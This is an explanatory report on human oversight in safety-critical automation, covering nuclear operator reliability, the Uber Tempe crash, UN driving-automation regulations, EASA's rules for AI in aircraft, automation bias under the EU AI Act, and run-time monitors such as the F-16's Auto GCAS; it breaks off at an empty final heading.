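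In one common method, the analyst uses decision trees to estimate the chance of particular mistakes, such as skipping a step or misreading an instruction. The analyst then multiplies each estimate by a recovery factor, the chance that nobody catches the mistake. If the first estimate is 1 in 100, an analyst who assumes that a colleague catches half of the mistakes gets 1 in 200. An analyst who assumes two independent checks, each catching nine mistakes in ten, gets 1 in 10,000.

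These figures are invented, but analysts do disagree this much. They have interpreted the recovery factors so differently that estimates for similar actions at different plants can be orders of magnitude apart. The method's guidance allows them to claim recovery only for specific reasons, but does not identify those reasons. The checks may not be independent either, since the same display can mislead both the operator and the colleague who checks the work.

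Such estimates can still help plant staff decide which actions deserve the most attention. They are weak evidence that crews will fail less than once in a thousand attempts, and a handful of timed trials is too few to show it.

### Reactors that claim to need no operator action

The largest recent change in US rules is Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, whose designers want to rely less on operators. The NRC finalized it in March 2026, more than a year before its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

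The federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, distinguish "interaction-dependent-mitigation" from "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives one example of self-reliant mitigation, a design that does not rely on humans for its core safety functions. Such a plant can use operators who work under a general licence, which reduces the need for site-specific licensing. Part 53 also lets companies use analysis to set the number of licensed operators. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) notes that earlier proposals of this kind would have required exemptions under the older rules.

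The general requirements for staffing, training and human factors apply to both kinds of facility, and the eCFR text still permits only licensed or generally licensed operators to operate the controls.

Removing a credited human response is usually safer, because the designer then has to show that the plant copes by itself. But labelling a plant self-reliant is like assigning it a hazard class, because an early judgement about the human role affects which requirements follow. The label can also save money on licensing and staff, which gives a developer a reason to want it, much as Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training.

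A reviewer would need to check what happens when operators do the wrong thing as well as when they do nothing. The IAEA already asks designers to assess whether an operator could worsen an accident through a mistaken action or diagnosis. Operators with little to do may also be less ready when they unexpectedly have to act. The NRC warns that too little work in highly automated plants can lead to inattention and to delayed or missed tasks.

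## Driving automation that hands control back to the driver

A driver who has to correct an automated car often has only a few seconds, whereas a nuclear operator may have 20 minutes to reopen a valve. No regulator can test a representative group of the people who will buy the car. Much therefore depends on what the driver is supposed to be doing before anything goes wrong.

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road continuously and correct the car without being prompted. At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when prompted. At levels 4 and 5, the car has to reach a safe state even if nobody takes over.

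A safety assessment assumes that a level 2 driver will notice the problem, but assumes only that a level 3 driver will respond to a request to take over. Companies that test level 4 designs on public roads often put a person in the driver's seat to supervise, and that person has the same duties as a level 2 driver.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the vehicle from a Volvo XC90. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

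| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman; the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The class alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; the system predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The class changes to "bicycle", with the same two predictions in turn |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The class returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
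| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The class is "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The safety operator begins to steer |

The car had a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected the woman early enough to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

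The extra sensors gave little protection against these mistakes, because all their data went through the same classification and prediction steps. One design error could defeat all of them, as in a common-cause failure. Uber could have foreseen the situation, because its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators trained for pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks.

### Why the car did not brake

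Uber had limited its system's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 g, and the system could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

Afterwards, the system would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, which was reasonable because sudden braking can also cause crashes.

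When the system recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the recorded speeds, of how fast the car would have been going at that point if it had started braking immediately.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
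| Same maximum, but increasing by 20 m/s² each second | 23 mph |
| Same maximum, reached instantly | 18 mph |
| The car's full braking capability, reached instantly | Stops just short |

Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the last two rows are too optimistic. The estimates suggest that removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little, because the system could increase its braking only slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, raised the limit on how fast braking could increase to 20 m/s² per second, and let the system brake to reduce the severity of a collision.

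### The safeguard Uber disabled

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the Volvo features incompatible with Uber's system because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

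Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors. However, the British testing organization Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, which either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

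Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018 by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on how to prioritize braking commands. Volvo's safeguards could then stay on while Uber's system drove.

### What the safety operator was assumed to do

Volvo's automatic braking was disabled and Uber's own was restricted, so Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. She had to watch the road, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene when a collision was imminent. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

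The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The lower figure is counted from when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. Stopping would have taken about 2.1 seconds, leaving nearly two seconds to respond. This slightly understates the time available, because a braking car covers less distance than one travelling at constant speed. Based on the distances, the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking fully.

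Even an attentive operator would have had to realize that the car was not going to respond. It normally braked for obstacles by itself and gave no sign that it had misclassified this one. An operator who waited to see whether it would brake would have lost much of the available time. The NTSB's estimate shows that an operator could have responded in time, but not how often operators would have done so.

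The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. Before the crash, she looked down for five seconds, then looked back at the road about one second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had banned phone use while driving. A company can reasonably expect a trained employee to follow such a rule, but between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken it, even though it checked the cabin videos only occasionally. It had no record of reviewing this operator's videos.

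Uber had also removed a safeguard against inattention. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee, whose main job was to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, explaining that the new tablet made recording easier and that the change let it operate more test cars. A second person in the car would have made it harder for the driver to watch a television show.

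When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again, monitored the operators' attention in real time and limited the speed to 25 mph.

### How Regulation 157 sequences a takeover

Many countries require an independent authority to approve a car before it goes on sale, often under common rules written at the United Nations. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers level 3 systems that drive within a lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The maximum speed allowed for these systems was originally 60 km/h and rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

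While the system is active, it does the driving. It must brake by itself in an emergency, using the car's full braking capability if necessary. For a car that cuts in at a lower speed, the regulation sets a formula. Provided the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system has to avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

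where v is the difference in speed. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation does not count on a driver who is reading to respond that quickly.

When the system reaches a limit it cannot handle, it issues a request that the regulation calls a transition demand.

1. The car signals the request visually and by sound or vibration. It also switches off any film or other entertainment on its built-in displays.
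2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally may not stop.
3. Within 4 seconds, it escalates the warning and adds a vibration or other physical signal.
4. If the driver has not taken over, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request started.
5. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, normally decelerating by no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

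For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The request must therefore start at least 520 metres before the event. For an unforeseen event, the request starts when the system detects the problem.

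The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a takeover request. Otherwise, it must have detected at least two different signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it gives a warning and, after at most 15 more seconds, issues a takeover request.

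After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting the minimum 10 seconds. The system may then be unable to meet all the regulation's requirements, but it must still aim for a safe handover to the driver. The driver is therefore most important as a backup after such a failure, when the automation is least dependable.

### How quickly drivers take over

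Ten seconds is longer than most drivers need to begin responding. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to nearly 20, and drivers varied more in experiments with slower averages. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or doing another visual task, and responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover.

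These findings resemble those for pilots, who also respond faster to an event they expect. Many takeover experiments include several requests in one session, so they may underestimate how long a driver would take to respond after months without one.

An average also reveals little about the slowest drivers. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, with no emergency ahead, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked. The lack of urgency probably explains some of the longest times, but a 10-second limit would still have triggered the minimum-risk manoeuvre for some of these drivers.

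Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or deliberately switches the system off. A driver can do any of these before understanding the traffic. Regulation 157 only partly addresses this problem. If a driver responds to the request only by holding the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. This check prevents a sleepy driver from ending the automation by grabbing the wheel, but cannot show that the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

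### How Regulation 171 checks a supervising driver

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout. Because the driver has to notice problems without being asked to take over, the car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. The table shows the latest permitted times, at speeds above 10 km/h, for a driver who does not respond to any warning.

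| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s (10 s if the driver's eyes are on the road) | 5 s |
| Stronger warning | 10 s later | 3 s later |
| Instruction to take direct control | No separate limit | 5 s after the stronger warning |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 10 s after the stronger warning | 10 s after the stronger warning |

A driver who keeps looking away therefore gets a first request within 5 seconds, and the car starts to stop itself within 18 seconds. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 650 metres in those 18 seconds.

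These rules would have interrupted the Tempe operator's 26.5-second look at her phone well before it ended. They might have helped much less with her last look before the crash. It lasted about five seconds, so the first request could have come one second before impact, as she was already raising her eyes. The regulation also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. But manufacturers choose the method, so whether this requirement would have helped depends on the design.

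The regulation requires the car to keep automatic emergency braking active while the assistance system is on, which would have ruled out the arrangement in Tempe. Designers must also keep the system's actions controllable and account for the driver's reaction time. Like the FAA's 1988 circular, the regulation does not give that reaction time in seconds.

The main weakness of monitoring is that current systems cannot directly detect cognitive disengagement, when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else. The United Nations acknowledges this in the regulation and also warns that drivers tend to supervise less as the automation improves. A manufacturer that improves the automation could therefore reduce the number of situations that need a correction but also make drivers less likely to provide one.

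Regulators are allowing level 2 systems to do more. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a UN working party agreed in January to let cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. The council campaigns for road safety and considers the technology risky. A further proposal from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

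A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, so monitoring the eyes is probably a better test of supervision than requiring hands on the wheel. But a driver whose hands are in their lap needs extra time to steer. Dropping the hands-on request also leaves eye monitoring as the car's only check, and it cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

### Self-certification and the Tesla recall

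In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale, but it can investigate suspected defects afterwards and seek a recall. When the NTSB examined the Tempe crash, it found no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and no protocol for assessing them. Submitting safety self-assessments to NHTSA was voluntary. The NTSB recommended making them mandatory and having NHTSA check whether the plans in them included adequate monitoring of operators.

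Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers were using it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. According to the recall notice, the controls on Autosteer, the steering function, might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but it sent the cars a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers.

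In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion.

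A recall can draw on evidence from millions of real drivers, which no approval test can match. Tesla could also update its cars remotely, whereas airlines took much longer to install changes to the 737 MAX. But the evidence includes deaths, and NHTSA started to question the remedy only after Tesla had distributed it. Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer must demonstrate its driver monitoring to get approval before sale. That does not guarantee that the monitoring will keep drivers attentive over years of use, so the regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service.

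### What a fallback without a driver changes

When a driver fails to respond to a takeover request, the minimum-risk manoeuvre stops the car, which might otherwise crash. Stopping is usually much less dangerous, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer stopping place, such as the hard shoulder.

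An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a car asks the driver to take over once every 100 hours, and 1 request in 100 goes unanswered. If every unanswered request led to a serious crash, the rate would be

10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Now suppose the car stops itself, and 1 such stop in 1,000 leads to a serious crash. The rate falls to

10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Without the fallback, the car would achieve the same rate only if drivers missed no more than 1 request in 100,000, which no practical trial could demonstrate. Even if drivers never responded, the car with the fallback would have a rate of 10⁻⁵, one-tenth of the rate for the car without it when drivers responded to 99 requests in 100.

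The manufacturer then has to supply different evidence, mainly about the stop, which has to work in the conditions that caused the request. If heavy spray obscures the sensors' view of the road, the car may need to ask for help and find a safe stopping place at the same time, so the two problems are not independent.

A fallback also helps only if the system recognizes that it needs one. In Tempe, the software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for any takeover request. Suppose the car in the example also fails to recognize a deadly hazard once in a million hours. That adds 10⁻⁶ per hour to the crash rate, ten times as much as the unanswered requests add. A supervising driver might catch some of these hazards, but a level 3 driver who is allowed to read will probably catch very few.

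Regulation 157 requires the system to recognize every situation in which it has to hand over control, and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver in conditions that the regulation's specific tests do not cover. Both requirements are hard to prove because a manufacturer can test only a sample of what happens on roads. UN regulators have also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, including those in cars without a driver. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use), pass an audit of how it manages safety, and report on its vehicles in service. The UN's vehicle forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026, but it is unclear whether the forum has adopted it.

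A separate collision-avoidance system can reduce the reliance on the main system to recognize its own failures, if the two use different sensors and software. It can brake for an obstacle that the main system has misclassified, much as a run-time monitor can intervene when an aircraft's complex controller goes wrong. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could have braked for the obstacle without the operator looking up from her phone.

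## Human oversight and run-time monitors for AI in aircraft

Uber's software misjudged a pedestrian while the car's sensors were working, and designers of AI for aircraft face the same kind of error. Most of the systems that companies have brought to European regulators contain a learned component, often a neural network. Training adjusts the component's many numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has proposed rules for such components that rely heavily on human oversight. Engineers can also use a run-time monitor, which tracks a complex controller and takes over, without waiting for a person, just before the controller would break a safety limit.

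### Why learned components strain a safety assessment

In a conventional assessment, engineers trace a malfunction to a broken part or to software that does not meet a written requirement. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that this is harder for data-driven systems, because requirements may not fully describe how such systems behave. For example, nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every kind of light, so training examples take the place of a written requirement. If the examples leave something out, the component can give a wrong answer even though nothing is broken.

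A runway detector, for example, can miss a runway, report one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. An analyst can include such errors in the functional hazard assessment, but it is hard to say how often they will occur because the analyst cannot list all the circumstances that cause them.

EASA requires the applicant to define the conditions in which the system may operate, called its operational design domain, and show that the evidence covers them. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking whether each has enough data and whether the model is stable there.

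The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of quantities used to describe the domain. If the applicant uses ten quantities, such as height, visibility and sun angle, and splits each into ten bands, there are 10¹⁰ boxes. Testing each box once, at one test per second, would take about 317 years. Engineers can merge boxes or argue that some combinations never occur, but then the claim of completeness depends on those arguments. Ten quantities also leave out much of what a camera captures.

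Learned components also make errors that are hard for a person to spot, because a wrong answer usually looks the same as a right one. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system operating beyond its limits may offer "made-up solutions" without telling the user. If a system recommends an airport for a diversion, the crew can check the advice properly only by reviewing the weather, fuel and runway data themselves, which is the work the system was meant to save them.

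Developers hope that explanations will help crews oversee AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the software is intended to make its reasoning traceable. A crew can use a trace of the reasoning to find a faulty step. The trace is less useful when the software has left out a consideration, because the crew has to notice something that is not on the screen.

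### Who has authority at each level

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with their users. The table combines EASA's four main levels with the sublevels that Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, set out for Halldale.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Has no direct interaction with it |
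| 1A | Assists the person, for example by analysing information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between decisions | Decides and acts |
| 2A and 2B | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with the person | Oversees the AI |
| 3A | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Cannot override it |

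The credited human response changes with the system's level. A pilot using a level 1 system has to recognize bad advice before acting on it. A pilot using a level 2 system may have to catch a bad action in progress, much like the driver of a level 2 car. At level 3A, the person may first have to turn their attention back to a system they were not watching.

EASA's March 2024 guidance paper includes an example in which cameras help the aircraft classify nearby objects and people. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* reports that the flight crew monitor this system and can override or disconnect it at any time. The crew have the authority to override the system, but an assessor would still need evidence that they notice a misclassified object soon enough to intervene.

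An AI system with a low level of authority can still be hazardous, because a pilot who follows its bad advice can crash the aircraft. EASA told Halldale that it treats safety impact as a separate criterion from the system's authority.

Approvals are likely to start with modest functions. Dubois of Aviation Week, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerts to come first, followed by traffic detection. Mitchell said EASA did not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a 3B system before 2050. His dates are second-hand, and EASA is already writing guidance for level 3.

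### EASA's 2025 proposal

In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems at levels 1 and 2. The proposal builds on EASA's 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

Under the assurance part, an applicant has to define the operating domain, show that the training and test data represent it, keep the data sets independent, and track the system's performance in service. These duties are meant to catch errors before a pilot has to, and to reveal any that get through.

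On human factors, EASA told the regulators' conference that it looks for "a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery", and that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask applicants whether the expected role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". Boeing would have struggled to answer that for MCAS in 2012, because its simulator sessions left out the abnormal warnings. But an applicant could still answer with expert opinion, as under the FAA's 2024 circular.

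EASA also moved over-reliance on AI from the ethics assessment to human factors, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. This is sensible because a human-factors team can measure over-reliance by giving crews wrong advice in a simulator and counting how many follow it.

EASA described two further limits to Halldale. A certified system may not keep learning in operation, so the tested version stays in service until the company makes a documented change. The proposal also initially caps how critical a function an AI system may perform. This cap is probably the strongest protection against relying on an inattentive crew, but only if the applicant judges criticality without assuming that the crew will cope. An MCAS malfunction was classified as "major" on that assumption.

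The consultation was due to last three months but ran for four, until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's register. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The association's position would exclude much of level 2. In September, AVweb found that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

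Companies that will need approvals helped to draft the text. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) lists Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the training company CAE in the rulemaking group, alongside the FAA. Regulators need this expertise for the same reason they delegate work to manufacturers. The firms also have an interest in how much proof the rules require, so the responses will be worth reading closely when they are published.

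The general framework does not yet specify what an aircraft designer should submit. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that a second proposal would apply the framework to the individual fields of aviation in 2026. The register listed no such proposal in late July, and AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September. Certification work has gone ahead without it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) noted that the agency was already applying its guidance papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one particular design.

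EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance paper for comment in June 2026. The draft adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agency noted that the person using a level 3 system may be somewhere else or not present at all. A designer therefore cannot count on a pilot to correct such a system.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a programme of work and does not bind applicants. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once trained, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA favours starting with low-risk applications. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because people have to remain responsible for what it does.

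### Article 14 and automation bias

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The act puts its main duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

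The last requirement is difficult to meet for an aircraft in flight. A factory machine can usually stop where it is, but if a pilot stops the software flying an aircraft, someone or something else has to take over immediately, possibly in a steep bank near the ground. A stop control on an aircraft therefore needs a backup that is ready to fly it.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. The bias can make people act on a wrong output or overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the second case, in which a forklift's AI is supposed to detect collisions and brake. The AI does not recognize a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes,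 and the driver gets no warning.

Hobbs and Li (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, note in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that operators may rely on automation more when they are overwhelmed. A crew may therefore check the AI least in an emergency, when a mistake would do the most harm. Hobbs and Li add that people tend to start by assuming automation is perfect and to lose trust quickly once it errs.

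Automation bias can cancel some or all of the benefit of a more accurate system. As a hypothetical example, suppose an advisory system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and pilots catch 90% of its errors, so one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and uncaught. The developer then makes the system ten times as accurate. A pilot who gets 2,000 recommendations a year now sees an error about once in five years instead of twice a year, and has little reason to keep checking. If pilots now catch only half of the errors, one recommendation in 20,000 is wrong and uncaught, which is only a twofold improvement. If they stop checking altogether, the rate returns to one in 10,000.

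Being aware of the bias may not do much to prevent it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, lists common but mistaken assumptions about overseers. These include that operators have suitable means of overriding a system, that explanations improve oversight, and that a human and a machine together work better than either alone. Any of these can be true of a particular design, but a safety assessment should not take them for granted.

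The act does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. It requires a second person only when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, in which case two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, also describes a duty to build in constraints that the system cannot override. That wording comes from the act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation but are not binding. Unlike a stop button, such a constraint works even if the overseer isn't watching.

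Oversight can also work more slowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an air traffic control example in which experienced controllers continually test the AI, look for errors common to several sectors, and decide in which situations to use it. Safety engineers then trace the causes of the errors. This arrangement suits human abilities better because nobody has to rescue an aircraft within seconds. It finds recurring errors, but it does not protect the first flight that encounters a new one.

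Article 14 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 of the act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists 17 sets of rules that the agency may need to amend. The meaning of a stop control in a cockpit will depend on that rulemaking.

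The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither date is a deadline for EASA's own rules. Ståhl and Romani describe how the same law took machinery out of the directly applicable regime and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules. Machinery is now in much the same position as aircraft, and they worry that workers have no firm protection in the meantime.

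### How a run-time monitor works

Hobbs and Li classify human oversight by the person's place in the decision loop. A person in the loop approves every action, while a person on the loop supervises as the machine acts. They consider on-the-loop oversight appropriate where human decisions may be too slow. But a supervisor who is too slow to approve an action may also be too slow to correct it, and run-time monitors are meant for that situation.

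A run-time monitor, like MCAS, is a control layer. It is used with a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a switching rule and a backup. The monitor and the backup have to be simple enough to verify thoroughly. The complex controller normally flies the aircraft. The monitor predicts where each command would lead, and if that would be unsafe, the switching rule hands control to the backup. In some versions, the monitor changes the command slightly instead.

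The switching rule is less obvious than it sounds. It is too late to switch when the aircraft reaches the ground, or even when it is close to it. What matters is whether the backup could still save the aircraft. Call a state (a position, speed and attitude) recoverable if the backup, starting from there, keeps the aircraft safe from then on. The rule is then:

1. Predict the state that the controller's command would produce by the time of the next check.
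2. If that state is recoverable, carry out the command.
3. If it is not, ignore the command and let the backup fly.

An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this rule, whatever the controller does. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state. When it rejects a command, the aircraft is still in a recoverable state, so the backup works. The argument does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions, so it can apply to a neural network. Hobbs and Li expect run-time monitoring to be the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of the networks themselves. They cite the 2017 and 2021 editions of an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft as the first certification guidance of this kind.

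### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The best-known run-time monitor in aviation is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors the flying of human pilots and contains no machine learning. It entered service in 2014 on F-16 fighters with digital flight control computers, after more than three decades of research. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented and fly into a hillside. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

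The system's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a recovery that overstressed the aircraft, or began because of a false reading, could kill a pilot who had been in no danger. Pilots would also soon stop using a system that kept interrupting low-level flying. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off, and then it would prevent no collisions.

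The second requirement explains why Auto GCAS acts so late. It is designed to intervene only after the point at which a human pilot would already have pulled up. Only an automatic system can wait that long, as a rough calculation for an invented dive shows. At 250 metres per second and 30 degrees nose-down, an aircraft loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling level takes perhaps one second. The height lost in the pull-up is

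(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)],

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, n the load in g and γ the dive angle. At 5 g, this comes to about 210 metres. With the roll, the recovery takes 335 metres.

| Who starts the recovery | Delay | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | None | 335 m |
| Pilot who meets the three-second convention | 3 s | 710 m |
| Pilot who takes 8 to 11 s to respond to an urgent alert | 8 to 11 s | 1,335 to 1,710 m |

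A fighter pilot flying low on purpose will usually react much faster than the airline pilots the last row is based on. But an alert early enough to give every pilot time to react would also sound in many dives that were going as planned, and pilots would learn to ignore it. A system that acts without waiting for the pilot can intervene later and be safer.

According to Hobbs and Li, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. Counts of prevented accidents are often speculative, but this one is more believable because the system activates so late that a pilot who was going to recover would normally have done so already. The count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and flights on which pilots had switched it off, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. It also comes from aircraft with human pilots. A learned controller might reach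 states that pilots seldom enter, and the backup has to work there too.

### When the guarantee fails

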